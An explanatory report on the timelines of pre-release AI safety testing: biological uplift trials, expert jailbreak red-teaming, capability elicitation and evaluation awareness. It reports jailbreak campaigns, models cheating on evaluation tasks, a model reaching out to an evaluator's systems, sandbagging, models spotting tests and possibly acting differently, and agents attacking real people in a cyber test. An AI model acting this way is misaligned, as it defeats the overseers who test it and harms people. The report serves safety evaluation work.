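### Where the time went

A company that wanted to run a human uplift trial before every release would need to know which stages it must repeat each time and which of those it could shorten.

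| Stage | What it involved | Time floor |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Inventing the tasks, success criteria and analysis plan | Soft |
| Piloting | Trying out the tasks and estimating how many people would succeed | Soft for a repeat, hard for a new task |
| Ethics approval | Review of the plan and all later changes by an ethics board, plus a biosafety committee | Soft for the wait, hard for the deliberation |
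| Recruitment | Looking for 160 volunteers and enrolling 153 | Soft |
| Participation | 39 four-hour sessions over 58 days | Mostly hard |
| Analysis | Judging the last samples and comparing the groups | Soft, apart from the final checks |
| Publication | A paper on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session | Soft |

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, expects future trials to need less preparation without any loss of rigour, because the team has learned so much about running them. The co-author says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation, and that money matters less. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of the cost is fixed, so giving participants one more model adds little.

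A repeat could reuse the tasks, but a trial with new tasks would need new pilots, and each pilot would take at least as long as people need to perform the task. Pilots can also mislead, as Active Site's did. So few people passed the warm-up at first that on the second day the researchers relaxed the standard for moving on. After the sessions ended, they also lowered the success threshold for virus production, but before learning who had been in which group.

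Participation is the hardest stage to shorten. Each participant had up to 156 hours in the laboratory, in morning or afternoon shifts of four hours. Eight-hour days could have fitted those hours into four weeks, but the laboratory would have needed twice as many places, and the cells would not have grown any faster. Participants would also have had half as many days to see a result, work out what went wrong and start again. The eight weeks could probably be shortened somewhat, but nobody has tested by how much. Participation may even need to be longer, since Hong and colleagues suggest that future participants might need more time to finish.

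According to METR, four frontier models launched during the trial. Active Site gave the AI group OpenAI's GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models. Keeping the original models throughout would have made the result easier to interpret, but those models were already going out of date.

Developers also change models without announcing it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had experience of uplift trials. One had noticed the same model starting to refuse many more requests, and warned that in a three-month study this could mean "comparing apples and oranges". A developer testing its own unreleased model can keep the version fixed, but if it later retrains the model or changes the safeguards, the participants will have tested a version that won't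 be released.

The 180 days before publication matter much less for a release decision, because a company does not need to wait for a paper. The main result is two counts, and Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group. With the tasks, approval, staff and volunteers in place on the first day, a trial like this could deliver its main result in a little over eight weeks. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. In its account, METR accepts that a trial for every release is infeasible and proposes roughly two a year.

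### How many people a clear answer needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Suppose a share *p₁* of people succeed without AI and a share *p₂* succeed with it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. As with margins of error on benchmarks, halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. The table uses a baseline success rate of 6% without AI, close to what Active Site observed.

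| Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 21% | 77 |
| 18% | 111 |
| 13.5% | 241 |
| 12% | 353 |

With about 77 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 21%, more than triple. If AI only doubled the success rate, the trial would probably miss it. Hong and colleagues did a similar calculation with a slightly different statistical test and found about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

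The researchers had planned for a stronger test. They expected from their pilots that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect that gap. Outside predictions were also too high. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

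When so few people succeed, a few more successes can reverse the result. If three more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 9.1%, and AI would have appeared to help.

Detecting a rise to 13.5% would take about 480 people. With three times as many laboratory places, they could all take part at once and the trial would still last eight weeks. In Active Site's laboratory, three successive cohorts of 160 would take at least 24 weeks, and each cohort would probably use newer models than the one before. A larger sample therefore doesn't have to make the trial longer, but avoiding the delay means finding more laboratories, supervisors and volunteers at the same time.

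Most uplift trials are smaller still. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 of them in interviews with researchers, and the median trial had 110 participants. A trial with 55 people in each group and a 6% baseline would have 80% power only if the rate rose to about 24%.

Researchers can get more information from the same participants by measuring intermediate steps, as Active Site did. More participants complete these steps than finish the whole task, so chance has less influence on the comparison. But someone who completes most of the steps still doesn't have a working virus, so a company has to decide how much partial progress should concern it.

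### What shorter studies measure

A study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, needed each participant for only a few days. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience two attempts at a task that took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The researchers report that four of the five AI users finished, compared with three of the five others.

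Ten people are too few to tell this result apart from chance. Even if all five AI users had finished and the other group still had three successes, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour 22% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on statistical significance, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommend dividing the work into segments and closely observing how AI helps or misleads people in each. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT with video and audio capabilities repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Close observation can show a developer where a safeguard might work, but not whether a model has crossed a threshold that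 depends on how many more people would succeed. Even if the task takes only three days, the researchers say that such studies can take months to plan and run.

Studies done on computers need no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that Scale AI and SecureBio ran with novices. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, typically did one longer task each. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours, which would fit into two working days.

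The written part still took two months, and Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection. Most of that time came from giving ten people a long list of questions. Fifty people could have finished the list much sooner, although the researchers would have had to recruit and train them.

The computer-based trial found a fourfold gain in accuracy, while Active Site's laboratory trial found no clear gain in completing the core tasks. Both used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the gap. The participants and scoring also differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. In the laboratory, participants had to recognise healthy cells, handle equipment and recover from their own mistakes, and both groups in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

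In the computer-based trial, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The result shows the combined effect of AI and extra time, which is relevant to a patient attacker, but it does not show that the novices had become as capable as specialists.

Shortening a computer-based trial could hide some of the uplift. Scale AI reports that the largest gaps between people with and without AI appeared on the longer, more complex tasks. A trial of half-hour questions might therefore underestimate how much AI helps someone who works on a problem for days.

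Participants' early impressions can also mislead. Between the second and eighth weeks of the Active Site trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. A survey at the end of a one-day study would have missed this change.

Short trials have still influenced decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran novice trials on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and the uplift it found contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. A quick trial may be enough for a decision like that, because if people make much better plans with AI, a company has a reason to add safeguards before finding out whether they could carry the plans out. A quick trial that finds no benefit is much less informative. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early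 studies of attack planning, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no statistically significant benefit from AI. Neither study could show how much stronger models would help someone with several weeks and a laboratory.

Readers of a system card often cannot tell which kind of trial a company ran. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues asked, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?"

### Novices and experts

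Novices may be the wrong people to test. Someone with scientific training already has most of the skills needed to cause serious harm, so a little help from AI might be enough to make them dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, a company that waited for novices to succeed would learn of the danger late.

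On the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of AI depended on participants' previous experience in biology. This is weak evidence, because the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It therefore cannot show how much AI helps trained scientists.

Testing novices also remains worthwhile, because they vastly outnumber experts and several companies base their thresholds on people like them. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, inexperience protects the public less than many people assume, and even modest help for novices would matter.

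Trials with experts would probably take longer to organise. METR points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the research is new, and that work on dangerous topics needs closer oversight. Experts are also expensive. In a study of legal work that Paskov and colleagues discuss, researchers recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. And nobody can recruit real attackers, so every misuse trial has to use stand-ins with different motives.

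Experts would need less time than novices to learn basic techniques, but an original research project could easily take them more than eight weeks. Testing both groups need not double the calendar time, since the two trials can run side by side. But running both would roughly double the work, and the field is already short of people who can run such trials.

### Did participants use the models well?

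Active Site's participants may also have got less help from the models than they could have. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong in an experiment. In the computer-based trial, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected that a complete beginner would get little help from AI at first, but might do much better after six months of learning to use it.

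The evidence from the Active Site trial is less clear. Participants wrote an average of 23 prompts a day. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, though practice with AI might still help.

How much this objection matters depends on the trial's purpose. If the trial is meant to measure how much AI helped ordinary beginners in the summer of 2025, their clumsy use belongs in the result. But a release decision also has to account for later years, when people will have more practice and better software built around the model. Testing skilled users would better match those conditions. Organisers could train participants for longer, and this would not lengthen the review if they used older models and did the training before the new one was ready.

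Weaknesses in the models also contributed to the lack of uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks. It focuses on the planning stage of the molecular cloning task, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested several options at once and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded, and 12 of them completed the task.

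This changes how much of the failure seems due to a lack of practical skill. Twelve successes out of 56 would be 21%, but 12 out of 29 is 41%. The 41% may be too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants and coped better with poorly written prompts. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift.

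Forecasters who had learned the 2025 results expected little change in a 2026 repeat. The median respondent in Parry and colleagues' follow-up survey predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A trial would need about 9,500 people in each group to distinguish 7% from 6%.

The reanalysis makes a larger improvement plausible, at least on the cloning task. In the AI group, 60 of the 77 people got as far as requesting materials for it. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be a success rate of about 32% for the whole group, compared with 18% in the internet group. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but with 77 people per group it could easily miss even an improvement of this size. It would need about 146 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

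## How long does expert red-teaming take?

Red-teaming needs far fewer people than an uplift trial, because a single success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Experts at AISI have often found a serious failure in a frontier model within hours. The full campaigns still last weeks, because the company must repair each failure and the experts must then search again.

Expert red-teamers look most for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works on many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would probably need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one request is much less useful to them.

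### The steps of a campaign

The company first has to find experts and clear them to see an unreleased model and possibly dangerous information. It needs people with different skills, because an expert in attacking AI systems might get past the safeguards without noticing that the model's instructions would never work, while a virologist might never get past the safeguards. OpenAI describes an AISI team that combined both kinds of expertise.

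The testers and the company then agree on what counts as a failure. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a newer version of Anthropic's safety filters, red-teamers looked for a single approach that would get answers to all eight prohibited questions they were given. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. They would have found failures sooner with a lower threshold, so the time to a failure means little without the definition of failure.

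Companies and outsiders do not always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores jailbreaks on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to use and discover. A jailbreak's score can change even if the model stays the same. One that helped someone find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

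Next, the experts learn how the safeguards work before they start searching for failures. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, model variants with some protections removed, its internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Studying this material takes time, but it helps experts find weak points much faster than guessing would.

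| Step | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|
| Recruit and clear experts | Nothing |
| Agree on scope | A list of the risks, but not the finished model |
| Learn the system | Cleared experts and a working version of the safeguards |
| Search for failures | Some understanding of the system |
| Fix the safeguards | A failure that the company can reproduce |
| Retest | The finished fix |

Much of this work can overlap, and only the retest has to wait for a repair. One team can search for biological failures while another looks for cyber failures, and both can keep testing the old version while engineers repair the first failure. Some of the others they find in the meantime will have the same cause, so the same repair will fix them.

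### Campaigns on record

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the dates that developers have published. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the release. That period includes the recruiting itself, and OpenAI did not state how long the experts had access.

Red-teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, so about six weeks of it came after OpenAI launched the model on 13 May. The red-teamers could start before the model was finished because they worked with snapshots from different stages of training. However, some findings from early snapshots may not apply to the version the public gets.

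Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks on GPT-5 in 2025, with more than 70 experts and several checkpoints. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so this was not a fully independent test. The published description doesn't make clear how many hours the work took. The total would be 8,400 hours if 70 people worked full-time for three weeks, but only 560 if each gave one day.

OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026 and worked for more than a month, while OpenAI improved the safeguards in response to their findings. Before the launch, OpenAI fixed everything they found. The organisations could see how the filters labelled each message and how the monitoring model reasoned, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI prefers to bring the same organisations back for each launch because they already know its policies and safeguards.

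AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI made fixes between rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, and some of them worked on long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected that more red-teaming would find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI launched the model before AISI had completed a round without finding one.

Four private organisations tested the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, an attack had to unlock prohibited behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI, which had fuller access to the model's reasoning, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and it added protections against them. It did not publish how many hours the outside testers worked, so readers cannot tell how much weight to give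 their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak.

### How quickly experts find a failure

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has the clearest figures on expert effort. It compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system, while AISI needed more than seven hours on the second and had to invent a new one. A later figure is for cyber misuse, where safeguards have often been weaker. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

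| System | Type of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyber | Often "within hours" |

The first two rows show a roughly 40-fold increase, but each is a single result, and luck affects how soon an expert finds a failure. If experts find failures at a constant average rate, one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average of about two to 136 hours. Luck is less likely to explain the whole increase. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, the second would have taken at least 40 times as long only about 2% of the time.

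Safeguards have also improved unevenly. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking them took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies defend most heavily against biological misuse, and their filters for it may not stop other requests. AISI also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The improvement seems to come mostly from companies' work on safeguards, so a more capable model will not automatically take longer to break.

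These times cover only the expert's work and leave out recruitment, preparing the test and repairing the safeguards. They also don't show how long an ordinary attacker would need. AISI expects that a novice would have taken far longer than seven hours to develop the second jailbreak. But a determined attacker might have months, and can copy a jailbreak once someone publishes it.

### What it means when experts find nothing

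If a safeguard fails within ten minutes, experts have already learned something important. A strong safeguard takes longer to assess, because experts may have to search for a long time before they can conclude much from finding no flaws.

Suppose experts find failures at a constant rate of one per 40 hours of work. The chance of finding none in *t* hours is

P(none) = exp(−t/40)

The table compares this safeguard with one that is ten times as strong.

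| Expert-hours | Chance of finding nothing at one failure per 40 hours | Chance of finding nothing at one failure per 400 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 98% |
| 40 | 37% | 90% |
| 120 | 5% | 74% |
| 1,200 | Almost zero | 5% |

If an evaluator starts out thinking that the two safeguards are equally likely, eight hours of testing without finding a failure lowers the chance that the model has the weaker one only from 50% to 46%. After 120 hours without a failure, the chance is about 6%. Five experts working eight-hour days could do 120 hours in three days. To rule out a rate of one failure per 400 hours with similar confidence, they would need 1,200 hours without a failure, or six working weeks.

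Hiring more experts would shorten the six weeks by less than this calculation implies, because newcomers have to learn the system first. In the calculation, 150 people could do the 1,200 hours in one day. But suppose each newcomer needs 20 hours to understand the safeguards and finds nothing in that time. Three newcomers each working a 40-hour week would put in 120 hours, but only 60 would be useful, and their chance of missing the weaker safeguard's failures would be 22% instead of 5%. Fifteen newcomers each working one eight-hour day would also put in 120 hours, but they would spend all of them learning the safeguards. It therefore helps to bring back testers who already know the system.

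The rate can also fall during a search. Experts usually try their most promising ideas first, and people with similar training may repeat each other's work. Doubling the team then adds less than the formula implies. A company might learn more from adding a few people with a different background.

Skill matters at least as much as time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared random searches for jailbreaks with searches guided by expert knowledge. On the two susceptible models, the guided searches found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. If unskilled testers likewise found jailbreaks at a tenth of the expert rate, 120 hours of their work would equal 12 expert hours, and they would miss the weaker safeguard's failures 74% of the time.

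The same study found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either kind of search, although AISI's experts had broken the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. The results do not necessarily conflict, because the two tests may have used different requests and standards, and OpenAI changed the safeguards after AISI's finding. But someone who saw only the leaderboard could easily have concluded that GPT-5.5 had never had such a weakness. When a search fails, the leaderboard sensibly reports the cost of finding a jailbreak as "more than" the amount spent.

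Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a much longer search, a bug bounty that paid outsiders for the failures they reported. More than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the model's cyber safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible. If participants could find failures at an average rate of one per 334 hours, they would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 hours. A much lower rate could still matter after release, when far more people can try. At one failure per 1,000 hours, the bounty would have had a 37% chance of finding nothing, but 10,000 hours of attempts by the public would produce about ten failures.

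Hours spent on a bounty are also harder to interpret than hours spent in a laboratory. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the red-teamers reported their own development time. The researchers counted queries only from users who had triggered the filters more than 5% of the time, because others might have been using their free access for something else. Including unrelated use in a total makes a search look more thorough than it was.

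### Fixing and retesting

After a repair, testers can quickly check whether the old attack still works, because a computer can repeat it many times. In OpenAI's automated testing of GPT-5.6, for example, the best universal jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks in a hacking benchmark before extra protections were added and on none afterwards. Checking whether a different attack now works takes longer, because experts have to start a new search. AISI's repeated successes against the same model show why retesting the old attack is not enough.

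The new search also has to cover more than the part that changed. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, guided searches found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in xAI's Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other area, so tests limited to biology would have shown only the improvement.

A retest must use the exact version that users will get. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI made several updates, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked. More hours of expert work would not have fixed this.

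Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a timeline of the model's repair after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

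The 18 days between the order and its removal included time to review the evidence and reach a government decision, so they do not show how long the technical repair took. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, partly because every other model it tested could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but the episode shows that disagreement about severity can add to the delay. The repair also made the filter block more harmless coding requests, so testing a fix includes checking that the model is still useful.

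A company can speed up repairs by assigning more engineers. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Faster repairs may save more time than adding red-teamers. Suppose five experts together find one failure per working day, and each repair takes five working days, about as long as the week SecureBio waited for updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. Finding and repairing three failures in turn would take 18 working days. A final search of 120 expert-hours would add three days, for a total of 21. Doubling the number of experts would save at most three days, while halving the repair time would save seven and a half.

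Overlapping the work could save even more time. If the experts kept searching during the first repair, they could find all three failures by the end of the third day. If separate engineers repaired each one, the last fix would be ready on the eighth day, and the final search would end on the eleventh. But that search can't start until the last fix is ready, and if the experts find another serious failure, the company has to repair it and the experts have to search again.

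## Why does finding a model's full abilities take several rounds?

When an agent fails a task, either the model lacks the ability or the evaluator's software prevented it from succeeding. To find out which, evaluators have to read what the agent did, change something and run the task again. A safety assessment has to measure the model's best performance, because users and attackers will keep improving their prompts and tools after release.

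### The elicitation loop

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the nonprofit tries to find a model's full abilities. Staff first connect to the model and see how it behaves. With an unreleased model, they also have to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar connection faults. They then try the model on a small "dev set" of tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. They look for spurious failures, which are caused by the setup rather than the model's limits, and adjust the scaffold to remove them.

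One flaw often hides another. Suppose an agent fails a programming task because it cannot install a software package. Once engineers fix that, the agent gets further but reaches its limit on generated text. With a higher limit, it finishes the task but saves the answer in the wrong format. Repeating the first run a thousand times would not have revealed the later flaws, because every run would have stopped at the missing package.

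Extra machines shorten only the agent's runs in each round. If the runs, the reading and the repairs each take one working day, five rounds take 15 working days. With enough machines to finish each round's runs in two hours, five rounds still take more than 11 working days. Extra staff could shorten the reading.

Repeating a task does not always help explain a failure. METR found that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task that an agent always fails may be too hard for it or may be broken. UK AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that no model could have solved it. The model under test kept trying to cheat, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

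Evaluators can diagnose failures faster if they can read the model's written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues note that reading it helps distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on the model's abilities. This method is becoming less dependable, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

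After the adjustments, METR runs the model on a separate and larger set of test tasks. Tuning the scaffold on those same tasks could inflate the score, so the final runs have to wait until elicitation is over. METR runs each task six times. The roughly 1,000 runs take about a day in theory, but METR has to restart some of them when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Several people then review the runs that look like cheating, and staff check whether the model had a large enough allowance. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, though METR is trying to shorten it.

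AI agents can run some loops of this kind themselves. In one audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched 20 AI investigators at once, collected their findings, had a model propose 20 new directions, and launched another 20 investigators. It repeated this for about 50 rounds. The audit added to evidence that Opus 4.6, which reliably refused direct requests for help making illegal drugs, sometimes complied if the request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. The 20 investigations in each round ran at the same time, for a total of about 1,000, but the rounds had to run in order because each depended on the findings of earlier ones. If each round took an hour, the audit would take about two days. A loop in which people must read the results and repair the software would take far longer.

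### What METR's evaluations show about extra time

METR had very little time to elicit the full abilities of o1-preview and o1-mini when it tested them in 2024. These were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to miclchen, METR got access to o1-preview on 3 September and finished testing on 9 September, three days before the launch. METR found that neither model outperformed the best public model it had already tested, but it could not confidently estimate an upper limit on their abilities. A small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Low scores that are still rising quickly are weak evidence of safety, because another week of work might raise them further.

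Later evaluations lasted longer. METR described its work on o3, in April 2025, as taking place over "only three weeks". It received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release.

METR also looked for reasons its measurements of GPT-5 might mislead. A model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Better prompts and tools may not reveal this, because the model could keep failing on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that sandbagging was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" further increased METR's confidence in its results, though none of this work necessarily raised its estimate of GPT-5's abilities.

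Evaluators' public summaries usually give final estimates but not the score after each round, so it is hard to say how much an extra week adds. The closest evidence comes from January 2026, when METR remeasured 14 older models with more tasks and different evaluation software. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that the original setups had not missed much. However, METR changed the tasks and the software together, and a large change can still fall within a wide interval.

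Reviewing the runs can change an estimate substantially. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got very different time horizons depending on how it counted the cheating attempts. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it had to pass. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative tasks and a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, so it relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. An evaluator could therefore reword the instructions and run the tasks again, but that would take another round.

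An outside evaluator can also save time by using what the developer has already learned about the model instead of repeating the work. METR relied heavily on this information in its ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. But this makes the evaluator depend on the company it is checking. Anthropic also had the chance to edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. After its quick assessment of the earlier Mythos 5, METR said that a more confident judgement would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

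### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it can pass a safety assessment and then act differently with real users. Better prompts may not solve this problem, and evaluators often have to build a different test.

Apollo Research faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts seriously with what the developer intends. But the model's outputs often included statements that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take a long time to develop. It therefore gave no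 formal assessment, and Apollo and Anthropic jointly stated that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Apollo could have published its preliminary finding with a warning, but many readers would probably have remembered only that an outside evaluator found nothing wrong. But declining to give an assessment did not delay the release, and it left the public with one fewer outside judgement.

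AISI tested the same model for three working days and did publish results. It found no cases in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged AI safety research, and it measured evaluation awareness directly:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

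Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation much less often than the older models but was better at recognising evaluations when asked. An evaluator who only searched transcripts for remarks about testing would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. AISI warned that awareness of being evaluated might have affected its sabotage results, and that a model might sabotage research very rarely or wait until it was confident of not being caught. Apollo's impression that such remarks were frequent may not conflict with the 2.3% figure, because the two organisations used different scenarios.

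By December 2026 the problem had grown. UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

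A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere, so evaluators also need to know whether the recognition changes what it does. At Anthropic, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript for signs of this, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test appears connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which reports these figures, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. To measure that, evaluators would need to compare how the model behaves in similar situations when it believes it is being tested and when it doesn't. Anthropic's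 *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

Making a test more convincing takes several rounds too. The designers build a scenario, see whether the model recognises it as a test, work out what gave it away and try again. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. A scenario that convinces one model may not convince the next. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the newer model recognised more than three times as large a share of single test conversations.

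AI may not speed up this design work much yet. When METR asked models to invent new evaluations for AI research, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models might be better at improving an existing scenario than at inventing a new one.

Greater realism can also be dangerous. UK AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, which it reported in August. It tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It could not resume most of its testing until around the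 start of October. More computing power would not have shortened the pause much.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Evaluators can therefore act on a bad result without first building a more convincing test, but they have more reason to doubt a good result, since the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

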